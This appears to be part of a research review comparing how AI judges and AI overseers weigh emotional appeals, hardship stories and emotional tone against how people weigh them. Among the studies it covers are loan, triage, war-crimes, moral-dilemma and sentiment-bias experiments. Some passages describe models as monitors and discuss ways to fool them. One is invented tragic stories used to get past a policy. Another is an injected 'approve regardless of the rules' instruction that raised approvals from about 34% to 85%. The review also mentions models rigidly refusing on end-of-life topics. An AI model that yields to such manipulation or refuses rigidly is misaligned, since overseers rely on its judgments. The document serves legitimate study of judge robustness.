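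The 11 models behaved similarly overall. Their rankings stayed the same in roughly 48% to 68% of cases, and positive cases outnumbered negative ones for ten of the 11. This is fairly strong evidence against a large general discount in those models, because the human balance was so close to zero that a large discount would have made the models' balance negative.

The models matched people's average response but predicted individual verdicts poorly. Chen and Eger tested whether models could reproduce the majority's ranking of each pair and the effect of changing its emotion. Even with the best prompt for each model, macro F1 scores were between 0.32 and 0.49, while random guessing among three answers would score about 0.33. GPT-4o came first on three of the four tests. A monitor with this weakness might correctly estimate that emotion helps slightly in parliamentary speeches but fail to identify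 which speeches it helps.

Some of the mismatch is noise in the human verdicts. All five readers of a pair agreed in at most 16% of cases, and when there was no majority, the researchers treated the arguments as equally good. Readers would probably also have changed some rankings even if the emotion had stayed the same. This noise inflates both the positive and negative rates, so the difference between them is more informative than either rate alone.

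The comparison would also miss small effects of emotion in people and in models, and any small difference between them. Readers could only prefer one of two arguments or call them equal, so an argument could become noticeably more persuasive without changing its rank.

### Rating whole speeches

AI judges agree more closely with people when the texts are long and vary widely in quality. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 opening debate speeches. Fifteen people had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The researchers compared the models' scores with the human averages using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two judges put the speeches in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.66.

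This test is easier for an AI judge than ChangeMyView. Averaging 15 ratings removes much of the variation in personal taste, whereas each delta reflects one author's reaction. Some of the speeches were also incoherent in places. For example, GPT-2, a model from 2019, generated a speech on fuel tax that proposed acting "if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel". A judge can rank that speech below a professional debater's without knowing what moves an audience.

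Even so, Qwen2.5-72B was stricter than people with weak speeches. It gave the professional debaters an average of about 4, as people did, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Sternlicht and colleagues found that other strong models also tended to distinguish good speeches from bad ones more sharply than people did. This matters for measuring the discount because D cancels strictness that applies equally to every text, but not extra strictness towards weak ones.

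The ChangeMyView results also differ more with models than with people. Between purely emotional replies and replies with all three appeals, the success rate rose from 42% to 57% with people and from 24% to 66% with models. If models exaggerate differences in quality, they could reject purely emotional replies mainly because the replies are weak, rather than because they are emotional. Averaging across thousands of authors with different tastes would also narrow the gap for people. To separate these explanations, researchers would need emotional and unemotional replies that persuade people equally often.

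The judges' stated reasons concern structure and argument. Sternlicht and colleagues summarised the explanations that three models gave for their scores, and none of the ten most common points of praise or ten most common criticisms were about emotion. The praise included strong arguments, a clear stance and thorough use of evidence, and the criticisms included confusing points and the lack of a cohesive narrative. But a model's explanation may omit factors that affected its score, and the prompt asked for only one or two sentences. The prompt also asked about the quality of an opening speech, which may have steered the explanations towards structure.

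Combining AI judges did not bring their judgments closer to people's. An ensemble of the 15 strongest models scored 0.66, the same as GPT-4.1 alone. If several AI judges share a blind spot about emotion, having them vote is unlikely to remove it.

### Why the experiments disagree

The ChangeMyView comparison and Chen and Eger's experiment tested different kinds of text. On ChangeMyView, the discount appeared in replies that GPT-5.1 classified as containing emotion but no reasoning. Chen and Eger's texts were all arguments, and the rewriting changed how emotional they were without removing their reasons. A model could ignore a plea that makes no explicit argument and still respond much as people do when a good argument is made more moving. The results for replies with all three appeals are compatible with this.

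The judges also had different tasks. A ChangeMyView author has publicly defended a view and must decide whether to give up part of it. Chen and Eger's readers compared two arguments for the same side and had nothing to concede. Empathy may matter much more to an author asked to back down, so a model that undervalues it would show a larger gap on ChangeMyView.

The age of the models is a less convincing explanation. Chen and Eger's models all date from 2024 or earlier, while the ChangeMyView comparison included GPT-5.5, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B took part in both experiments. Comparing newer models' verdicts with those of these two on the same purely emotional replies would show whether newer models have begun to discount emotional appeals.

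The finding that AI judges don't heavily discount emotional arguments is the better supported of the two. It comes from a controlled experiment and covers the more common case, since 41% of the ChangeMyView replies combined emotion with reasoning and only 1% were purely emotional. It is plausible but unproven that AI judges discount purely emotional arguments. Such a discount could still matter for an overseer that reads slogans, appeals for money or short posts, where pure emotion is probably more common than on a debate forum.

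Reasoned arguments also tend to push people and models in the same direction. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Rankel and colleagues collected 3,000 human and 13,600 model ratings of how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. On average, people rated an answer as more plausible when they saw a model-written argument for it and less plausible when they saw one against it. Models showed similar patterns.

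Personal stories can also move both people and models. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of conversations about opinions with 266 participants, exchanges that included personal stories were the most likely to shift the positions of both the people and the models. This suggests that the models respond to more than formal argument. However, developers train chatbots to suit their users' preferences, so a model may give way to a user who shares a painful experience without being persuaded by the story. An overseer that reads the same story in someone else's conversation has no user to accommodate and might react quite differently.

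## Do sympathetic stories sway AI decisions as they sway people's?

When a written rule settles a case, a sympathetic story barely changes what AI judges decide. In moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, emotional details change most models' answers, though probably less than they change people's. Both results concern decisions on the merits, where ignoring emotion may be correct, as when a loan officer turns down an unqualified applicant who has a moving story.

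The evidence comes mainly from three experiments, and only two of them compared models with people on the same cases.

### Hardship stories and fixed rules

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models in the roles of loan underwriter, grade appeals officer and triage nurse. Each prompt contained the rules, the facts of the case and a statement that had no bearing on the rules. In one case, a homeowner with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage. The rules require a score of at least 680, so the correct decision is to refuse.

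Each case came in three versions. One added a hardship story, which in the mortgage case described insecure housing and personal danger. Another added a passage of about the same length about something unrelated, such as a botanical garden. The third changed a relevant fact so that the correct decision also changed. In the mortgage case, it raised the credit score to 700. The nine cases, each with three versions, three levels of emotional intensity and two writing styles (polished and clumsy), made 162 prompts.

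The models answered each emotional and neutral prompt 20 times, which produced 16,564 usable decisions. Hardship stories changed the rate of favourable decisions by −0.1 percentage points (95% CI −1.7 to +1.4). Stronger stories were no more effective than mild ones. Models decided differently on matched pairs of prompts 2.9% of the time, and these changes went against the applicant slightly more often than in the applicant's favour.

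Chun and Elkins also express the result as Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Cohen's *h* gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%. A rise from 40% to 50% gives an *h* of 0.20, while a rise from 0% to 10% gives 0.64. By convention, an *h* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The hardship stories had an effect size (*h*) of 0.003, while the paper puts the effect of emotional and other framing on human decisions at 0.3 to 0.8. In one run of the benchmark, the models approved about 34% of cases. An *h* of 0.3 would raise approvals from there to 49%, and an *h* of 0.8 would raise them to 73%. An *h* of 0.003 would raise them by just over a tenth of a percentage point.

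A model that refused everybody would also have an *h* of zero, so the third version of each case tested whether the models could change their decisions for a good reason. They gave the decision that the new facts required 82.2% of the time overall, and at least 97% of the time in the financial and medical cases. Most of the failures came from two grade appeals that depended on whether a student's documentation was good enough.

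The models could be swayed in other ways. When the researchers added an instruction to approve regardless of the rules, approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that hardly reacted. The models also noticed the stories. DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, mentioned the hardship story and dismissed it as irrelevant every time.

### Taking away the instructions

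The original prompts told the models to ignore the stories, so the result could just reflect that they followed instructions. Chun and Elkins tested this with ablations, repeating the experiment with part of the set-up removed or changed.

| Version of the experiment | Effect of the emotional story (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| No instruction about the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
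| No rule excluding the story, and the story placed among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Answers in ordinary prose | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
| Models that reason before answering | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 |
| Stories that another model wrote to be as persuasive as possible | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
| Cases with no clear answer | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 |

None of these effects differs reliably from zero, which is good evidence that the models did not need explicit instructions to disregard hardship. Chun and Elkins also call the effects practically negligible because each estimate is within 3 points of zero, but only the main experiment's interval lies entirely within that range. The other intervals include effects of 4 points or more, which would matter to a lender with thousands of applicants.

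The estimate was largest in the version where the sympathetic story appeared among the facts and nothing excluded it. That version is also the closest to ordinary messages, where people mix their circumstances with their request and nobody has labelled the sad parts inadmissible.

Stories may have more influence when the rule requires judgment. In one of the unclear cases, which asked whether a student's draft showed "substantial progress", an emotional story raised approvals by 8.2 points. The evidence for this is weak, since the interval (−1.5 to +17.9) includes zero. In a separate set of five immigration cases, stories had a small but statistically reliable effect of 0.8 points. Much of that came from Llama-3-8B, an older and smaller model, which shifted by 6.1 points. Yet in a case about an asylum deadline, stories of torture and persecution did not change any model's rate of favourable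 decisions.

The main average may slightly understate the models' sensitivity. In three of the nine cases, the rules already favoured the applicant, so a story could hardly help. The other six were so clear-cut that a model could have leaned towards the applicant without changing its yes-or-no decision.

### Human figures from other tasks

Nobody gave these nine cases to people. The human range of 0.3 to 0.8 comes from earlier studies of other tasks, so the paper's claim that models are about a hundred times more robust than people compares results from different experiments.

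Some of those studies asked people to choose between risky options after describing the same outcomes as gains or as losses. This framing effect need not involve a sympathetic story. The closest human comparison is a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which jurors heard evidence and were then told to disregard it. The evidence still affected their verdicts, with an *h* of roughly 0.30 to 0.45. But a juror who hears about an inadmissible confession learns something about whether the defendant is guilty. Loan officers might find a hardship story much easier to ignore, because it has no bearing on whether 672 is more than 680.

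The experiment therefore measures only the effect on the AI judge, which is close to zero, while the discount formula also needs the effect on people. Chun and Elkins say the most important next step is to test people on identical cases.

### A likeable war criminal

Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment allows a comparison with people because it had already been run with 31 US federal judges and 91 law students by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn, who adapted a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding war crimes by supporting another army. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his support specifically at the crimes.

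Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. The others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn also varied the precedent, the only difference that was supposed to matter legally. Half of the judges received an earlier ruling that supported the conviction, and half received one that supported reversing it.

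Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the same case 100 times, 25 for each combination of defendant and precedent. The table shows how often GPT-4o upheld the conviction for each combination, calculated from the differences they report.

| | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges | 56% | 93% | 37 |
| Law students | 77% | 77% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 84% | −6 |

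The human judges were far more lenient towards the remorseful defendant. GPT-4o was slightly harsher on him, but that difference could easily be chance. After adjusting for the precedent, the study's regression estimates a 41-point gap between the judges' response to sympathy and GPT-4o's. The interval is wide, from 11 to 71 points, because there were only 31 judges. This gap fits the formula for a discount, but with a sympathetic portrayal in place of an emotional argument.

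The gap also depends heavily on one small group. When the precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it for the sympathetic defendant every time, while the judges did so only about 40% of the time. That 40% represents roughly ten judges. Yet when the precedent favoured reversing his conviction, the judges upheld it about 83% of the time. Neither respect for the law nor sympathy would explain that pattern, so chance probably played a large part.

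The judges also may not have been responding to sympathy alone. The two defendants differed in nationality as well as attitude. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge could treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's state of mind at the time of the crimes, which is legally relevant. No judge gave that reason or mentioned sympathy.

Sympathy had no detectable effect on judges in a second experiment, which is a reason not to generalise from the first. The 61 judges decided which state's law should govern the damages for someone seriously injured in a car accident. One state capped part of the damages and the other did not. The law had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions either. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, those decisions were inconsistent and sometimes contained factual or legal errors. When Posner and Saran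 repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and other models, the models mostly followed the law and ignored sympathy. The models again differed from the judges, but in how reliably they applied the law, since sympathy had not detectably swayed the judges.

### One model is not a panel of judges

A hundred runs of GPT-4o are not comparable to a hundred judges, because the runs differ only through randomness in how the model generates text, while judges disagree because they have different experience and views. Posner and Saran point out that their significance tests therefore describe how stable GPT-4o is on this case. The tests cannot support conclusions about AI judges in general, however many runs there are.

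The researchers later reran the GPT-4o experiment with the same seeds, which are numbers that are supposed to make a model repeat the same random choices. Even so, 24 of the 100 decisions changed, though overall GPT-4o still followed precedent and ignored sympathy.

Differences between models can be far larger. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract for a better opportunity while compensating the other side. GPT-5 recommended breaking it 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Running either model thousands of times would not show what the other recommends.

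Posner and Saran therefore repeated the war-crimes experiment 14 times, using seven models and two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the output is. Ten of the repeats showed no sympathy effect. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures, and GPT-4.1 did so at the higher one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at the lower temperature. In 12 of the 14 repeats, the model's decisions were on average closer to the students' than to the judges'.

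Many of these models, but not all, therefore decide the same way whether or not the defendant is sympathetic. The effects that appeared at only one temperature may be noise, since a model with a stable tendency to favour likeable defendants should show it at both.

Posner and Saran suggest another reason why GPT-4o showed no effect. It could not process the longest documents, so it received summaries, which may have dropped subtle cues about the defendant. All the models that did show an effect had received the full documents. But a difference between the models seems more likely than missing information. The researchers report that the details that made the defendant likeable appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Telling GPT-4o to take sympathy into account did not produce an effect either.

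### Dilemmas with no agreed answer

Emotional details have a clearer effect on models when no rule settles the matter. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would prevent harm. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

The emotional version adds that the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help" can be heard on a recording. A second version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. In a third, the hostages are "your family". The researchers measured how much each change raised the probability of choosing to break the rule. They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, showing each person only one version of each dilemma.

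The table compares the shifts in percentage points. The models' averages are calculated from the study's results for each developer.

| Detail added | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Close relationship | 12.2 | about 5 |
| Emotion | 10.5 | about 6 |
| Explicit consequences | 8.3 | about 10 |

People reacted most to relationships and then to emotion, while most models reacted most to explicit consequences. Emotion affected the models about 60% as much as it affected people. Its average effect by developer ranged from 4.0 points for Meta's models to 8.2 for OpenAI's, all below the human figure.

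Explicit consequences are the closest thing in this experiment to a reasoned appeal. Emotion moved people about 2 percentage points more than consequences did, but it moved models about 4 points less, so models discounted emotion by roughly 6 points relative to people. The discount also appears in the odds of breaking the rule. People started at about a 57% chance of breaking it, and emotion multiplied their odds by about 1.6, compared with 1.4 for consequences. Models started at about 39%, and emotion multiplied their odds by about 1.3, compared with 1.5 for consequences.

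The size of the discount is very uncertain. The 95% interval for people's response to emotion runs from about 4 to 18 points, which easily includes the models' average. The models' averages come from 108 dilemmas, but the human averages come from only 20. Survey participants were told to follow their gut feeling, which may have increased the influence of emotion and reduced that of consequences. Most were European and under 35.

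The emotional versions also added relevant information. Screams on a recording show that the hostages are alive and suffering now, which is a reason to act quickly. Unlike Chun and Elkins, Sauter and Schirmer did not add neutral text of the same length to the original versions, so some of the shift could come from the extra detail.

### Exceptions and mismatches

Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more strongly to emotion and relationships than to consequences, as people did. But it did not respond to emotion in the same dilemmas as people. The rank correlation between its emotional shifts and theirs was only 0.195. GPT-4o-mini's correlation was higher, at 0.497, and Qwen3-4B's was negative, at −0.333. These figures are rough because they come from only 20 dilemmas.

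Some models overreacted in particular dilemmas. In one, about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, some models in the GPT-4 and Claude families switched completely from one answer to the other when the researchers added a description of anxiety and sleepless nights. In dilemmas about assisted death, by contrast, a vivid description of agony swayed people but not most models. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that safety training made the models rigid on that subject, but did not test this.

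A moderate average can therefore hide both kinds of error, much as it did in Chen and Eger's experiment with arguments. An overseer with this problem might give too much weight to distress in a complaint about online abuse and too little in a request about end-of-life care.

The researchers found that sensitivity to emotional details had declined across successive OpenAI and Anthropic models but increased in newer Llama and DeepSeek models. Emotional details moved GPT-5.1, the most recent OpenAI model in the study, by only 3.7 points. The researchers could also raise or lower one Llama model's sensitivity by altering its internal activity.

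### How much room the rule leaves

These results are consistent with each other if emotion has more influence when the rule leaves more open. Chun and Elkins's experiment and Sauter and Schirmer's both included Claude Haiku 4.5. Hardship stories changed its decisions by −0.2 points when a rule settled the case. In the dilemmas, emotion shifted the three Anthropic models' decisions by an average of about 7 points, with little variation between models.

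The hints of an effect in Chun and Elkins's unclear cases are consistent with this. A sad story can't change whether a credit score is above 680, but it could influence what a model counts as "substantial progress" on a draft.

This explanation is tentative because the experiments differ in other ways. The emotional detail was relevant in the dilemmas, where it described the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, but irrelevant by design in the mortgage case. The models may be responding to relevance more than to how strict the rule is. A better test would keep the story the same and vary only the rule, for example by comparing a fixed credit threshold with an instruction to approve applicants who are "likely to repay".

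### The case for ignoring sympathy

According to a Washington Post commentary on the war-crimes experiment, the result shows either that human judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom. The commentary is quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

One argument for ignoring sympathetic stories is that people who apply a rule should not reopen a question that its writers have settled. If a lender has decided that hardship does not count, two applicants with credit scores of 672 should get the same answer. If stories swayed the lender, the loan would go to the applicant who wrote the more moving one, and the ability to do that has little to do with need.

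The influence of sympathy is also hard to challenge. None of the 31 judges mentioned it in their written reasons, although it seems to have affected their decisions. A prosecutor who lost because the defendant was likeable would have read an opinion about statutes and precedents, with no mention of sympathy to object to.

Ignoring factors that the law excludes can also lead to better results. Posner and Saran discuss a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to flee, but many also considered how serious the charge was. A statistical model with the same information predicted the risk of flight better than the judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using it could reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. However, the model predicted a single measurable outcome, and most disputes have no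 such outcome that could be used to check whether ignoring sympathy improved the decision.

Indifference to sympathetic stories also makes an AI overseer harder to manipulate. A person or another model that wants a forbidden answer can invent a tragic story with little effort and try thousands of variations. If such stories worked, they would be an easy way around any policy. Chun and Elkins's results are encouraging on this point, but the researchers tested only 27 deliberately persuasive stories and did not refine them in response to the models' decisions.

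### The case against ignoring it

The opposing argument starts from the fact that no rule anticipates every case. Posner and Saran describe the realist view of law, in which judges sometimes depart from a rule because following it would be cruel or absurd. On this view, these exceptions keep the law tolerable and maintain public confidence in it. A judge who never makes exceptions would apply even a badly drafted rule.

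Emotional statements can also contain evidence. In one of Chun and Elkins's hospital cases, the patient complains of feeling unwell but has normal oxygen levels and a normal heart rate. Under the rules, distress alone does not justify priority, so the correct answer is to wait. A real nurse might treat the same distress as a sign of a problem the monitors had not yet detected.

Chun and Elkins mostly avoided this problem by writing their main stories to contain no relevant facts and by leaving out immigration rules with waivers that hardship might trigger. Their results show that models can ignore irrelevant emotion, but not that models would notice an important fact in an emotional statement. The closest test of this used stories that hinted at relevant evidence. Favourable decisions rose by 0.3 points, but the interval, from −6.7 to +7.9, is too wide to show whether the hints had an effect.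 Chun and Elkins warn that indifference may be undesirable in decisions about asylum, disability and end-of-life care.

Posner and Saran also argue that, because GPT-4o decided more like law students than like judges, anyone who thinks it was the better judge must think students are better judges than professionals. They consider this decisive, but the argument is weaker than they claim, because students could be better at ignoring an irrelevant detail in a simulated case and still be worse at running a trial, assessing a witness or recognising when a rule gives a bad result. The judges also had no more than an hour, and three of the 31 gave decisions that contradicted their own reasons.

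The experiment also does not show that the judges' sympathy was wise. The realist defence is strongest when a judge departs from a rule to avoid an injustice. Horvat's regret after the war might justify a shorter sentence, but it has little bearing on whether he had aided war crimes.

Sauter and Schirmer warn of "contextual blindness" in models that apply rules rigidly, such as failing to distinguish a routine act from an urgent necessity. But copying human sensitivity would also create problems, because the people in their survey were most willing to break a rule for someone close to them. Such favoritism is unacceptable in an official, even if it is understandable in a parent, so many AI judges should not aim to match people's average response.

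Whether a decision-maker should consider a hardship story depends on whether they have the authority to make exceptions. The underwriter in the mortgage case does not, so disregarding the story is correct. An asylum officer who must decide whether hardship justifies a waiver does have that authority, and would not be doing the job if they ignored the applicant's account. Most overseers that enforce a fixed policy are closer to the underwriter, provided that somebody else can handle exceptions.

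Posner and Saran propose a similar arrangement for courts, in which AI would decide low-stakes disputes that call for mechanical rule-following and human judges would review the results. The reviewers would need to know which cases involved a plea that might deserve an exception. The models Chun and Elkins tested had to list the information they had set aside, which could help reviewers find those cases. But only 54% of the models' responses to emotional stories included words such as "hardship" or "distress" in that list, so a reviewer who searched for those words would miss nearly half of the cases.

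## Can an emotional tone also raise or lower an AI judge's score?

An emotional tone can change an AI judge's verdict, and in tests so far it has mostly counted against the text. When researchers rewrote the better of two answers in a sad, angry or fearful tone, most judges switched to the worse answer. Hardship stories barely affected decisions under a fixed rule, but that result does not apply to every kind of emotional language.

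An AI judge is indifferent to emotion if adding it to a text leaves the verdict unchanged, averse if it lowers the score, and attracted if it raises the score. Whether the judge is discounting emotion depends on how people react to the same text. If a plea moves people, an indifferent judge discounts it, and an averse judge discounts it more. If the plea puts people off, an averse judge's lower score may match their reaction.

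### Measuring sentiment bias

Sentiment bias is a change in a judge's verdict caused by an answer's emotional tone rather than its content. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested for it as part of CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases in AI judges. They started with maths and science questions that have definite answers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote two correct answers to each, one clearer and more coherent than the other. It then rewrote an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the content, length and conclusion the same. The angry answer to a question about the total price of two cars is correct, but begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?"

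The judge compares the two answers before and after the rewrite. Some verdicts would change even if the judge saw the same pair twice, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract those changes:

E = CR − RR

The consistency rate (CR) is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees the original pair again. The robustness rate (RR) is the share that stay the same after the rewrite. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated 99.6% of its verdicts on the original pairs but kept 71% after the rewrites, so the excess (E) is about 29 percentage points.

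The excess does not show whether an emotional tone raises or lowers the judge's scores. To find out, researchers rewrite the two answers in an emotional tone, one at a time. If emotion lowers scores, the judge will switch its choice when the better answer becomes emotional, but not when the worse one does. The reverse is true if emotion raises scores. A test that added emotion only to the worse answers would therefore make a judge that penalizes emotion look unaffected by it.

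A changed verdict could also correct an earlier mistake. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticise CALM for not separating bias from ordinary error. Their own benchmark counts only pairs that the judge originally got right. The problem is small for the maths and science pairs, because the 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested chose the better answer at least 94% of the time before rewriting.

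### Aversion in 2024 and 2026

Ye and colleagues tested six models from 2024. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues applied the same test to seven language models, including two from the original study, and to eight typed decision models. A typed decision model gives a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text, so it is much cheaper to use as a judge.

The table shows how often judges kept their verdict after the better answer became emotional. Each figure is the group's median, and the 2024 medians are calculated from the six models' separate results.

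| Tone of the better answer | Six language models, 2024 | Five newer language models, 2026 | Eight typed decision models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 73% | 56% | 67% |
| Sad | 31% | 25% | 31% |
| Angry | 32% | 20% | 38% |
| Fearful | 27% | 24% | 27% |

When the worse answer became emotional, the judges kept at least 87% of their verdicts in 2024, and the medians in 2026 were 98% or 99%, as expected of judges averse to emotion. When the better answer was emotional, the median share of correct choices among the five newer language models fell from 97% to 30%. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly 18% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance.

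Newer language models have largely lost the bias toward an answer because of its position, but their aversion to emotional tone has not declined in the same way. Swapping the two answers changed 37 verdicts in every 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for the newer models. Emotional tone changed 17 in every 100 beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4o and 29 to 38 for the newer models. These figures for tone understate the aversion, because they include pairs in which the worse answer was the emotional one, where aversion would not change the verdict.

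An emotional tone reversed both uncertain and confident verdicts, as measured by the typed decision models' probabilities. Most other irrelevant cues, such as a claim that the majority prefers one answer, mainly changed uncertain verdicts. Sending only the uncertain cases to a second judge would therefore miss many of the errors that an emotional tone causes.

### Little sign of attraction

Researchers describing sentiment bias often warn that an emotional tone may raise a judge's score instead. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) suggests that a judge might mistake polite or emotional wording for quality. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the bias with a cheerfully worded answer claiming that 0.11 is greater than 0.9.

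In the 2026 test, only GPT-3.5 Turbo showed much sign of favoring an emotional tone. It chose the worse answer 5 percentage points more often when that answer was emotional, but it also chose the better answer 16 points less often when that one was emotional. A weak preference for emotion in the other judges might not have been enough to make a clearly worse answer win, so it could have gone unnoticed in their verdicts. But it would probably have raised the probability that the typed decision models gave the worse answer, which hardly changed or fell slightly when that answer became emotional.

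*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that persuasive wording, including appeals to pity, can inflate AI judges' scores on some tasks.

### Is emotion the cause?

The rewrites may have changed more than the tone. The angry answer about the cars is also rude, and an emotional explanation of a calculation may be harder to follow. Both answers in each pair were correct and differed mainly in clarity, so a judge could legitimately change its verdict if the rewrite made the better answer less clear.

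The judges' agreement makes this explanation more plausible. Some rewrites changed almost every language model's verdict and others changed almost none, and the prompt accounted for about 90% of the variation. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that either these pairs are hard for any model or the rewrites altered something besides tone. They note that only human ratings of the same answers could show which is true.

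Rewriting alone does not explain the result, though. GPT-4-Turbo also padded the better answers with redundant phrases, which should make them less clear too. The newer language models' median accuracy fell only to 85% with padding, compared with 30% with an emotional tone.

The tests are good evidence that AI judges are averse to emotional answers to maths and science questions, but they don't show that judges discount appeals that move people, because nobody measured how people react to the same answers. A student, too, might prefer a calm explanation to an angry one. A sad tone in a calculation also isn't much of an emotional appeal, since it gives the reader nothing to care about. Chen and Eger added or removed emotion in arguments about public issues, where feelings are more relevant, and found no general aversion in models.

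The size of the effect also depends on how the judge gives its verdict. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models score single answers from 1 to 10. A negative change in tone lowered scores by only about 0.07 points on average. Their positive version added neutral, scholarly wording, not positive emotion, so it did not test whether positive emotion raises scores.

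These results can both be right. The studies used different rewrites, and people who checked those used by Xu and colleagues confirmed that they preserved the quality of the answers. Also, when two answers are nearly equal in quality, a small deduction can reverse their order while barely changing a score out of ten. An overseer that chooses between two similar answers may therefore be more exposed to this bias than one that scores each answer separately.

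### Defendants who address a jury

Emotion is more relevant when a defendant speaks to a jury, but even there it can backfire. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, September 2026) tested 20 models as jurors across 432,000 decisions. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 deliberately contestable criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. The models judged each case with and without a statement of about 15 sentences in which the defendant appealed for sympathy, justified their actions, expressed remorse or combined these approaches.

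Wu measured the severity of a verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (the most serious crime). The effect of a statement is

SE = severity without the statement − severity with it

so a positive number means that the statement helped. Statements made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models. The effects ranged from +0.55 for Gemini 3 Flash to −0.59 for Qwen3. By this measure, Gemini 3 Flash was attracted to the statements and Qwen3 was averse to them.

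The jurors' explanations suggest why the same kind of statement can have opposite effects. One defendant who had concealed a murder weapon said she wanted to protect her family from retaliation, and a Gemini 3 Flash juror changed its verdict from guilty to not guilty. Other jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. But the statements in these examples contained more than emotion, because a threat to someone's family can be a legal defence and an admission is evidence.

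Wu therefore examined whether a statement's effect depended on how emotional it was. The lawyer rated the emotional force and remorse of each statement from 1 to 5. A modest majority of models, including Gemini 3 Flash, tended to give milder verdicts when statements had more emotional force. Some others tended to give harsher ones, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which hardship stories had barely swayed when a rule settled the case. A match between the defendant's background and the juror's assigned political outlook influenced verdicts more consistently than emotion or remorse did.

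People reacted to the statements much as the average model did. Twelve Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement, which made their verdicts 0.29 points harsher on average. On the same cases, the statements made the 20 models' verdicts 0.34 points harsher on average. This suggests the models as a group did not discount the statements more than people did, although the shifts for individual models ranged from 0.50 points milder to 0.92 points harsher. The human figure is uncertain because only 12 people took part, and giving both verdicts in sequence may have made them reluctant to change their minds.

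### Users who express emotion

Emotion in a user's own message usually affects the accuracy of a model's answer much less. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, took questions from six benchmarks and added a short sentence before each one expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. They left the questions unchanged. For example, they put "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" before a question about saving for a holiday.

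On school maths problems, DeepSeek answered 94.97% correctly without the added sentence and between 94.62% and 95.42% with it, depending on the emotion. Accuracy for Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 also changed by less than half a percentage point. GPT-OSS changed the most, falling by 1.8 points when the user sounded angry. Stronger wording made little further difference on medical questions, and sentences written by people had about the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

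Emotional tone made little difference in these results, but its effects varied more on questions about social situations. An emotion that helped one model with those questions could hurt another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context matters more when a task involves people's intentions and feelings. This may also apply to overseers, which often judge conversations rather than calculations.

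The experiment also reinforces the concern about CALM's rewrites. When the researchers paraphrased the maths question as well as adding an emotional sentence, accuracy fell by up to 7.8 points, far more than when they only added the sentence. Rewording can therefore matter more than the emotion it is meant to convey.

*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) found that the user's tone influenced how positive or negative GPT-4's replies were, which is separate from how accurate they were. On politics, policy and medical ethics, however, the model gave nearly identical answers whatever the user's tone.

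### When opposite effects cancel

An average near zero can mean that emotion had no effect, or that it helped some texts about as much as it hurt others. To tell these apart, researchers need the share of verdicts that improved, *u*, and the share that worsened, *w*:

net change = u − w

total change = u + w

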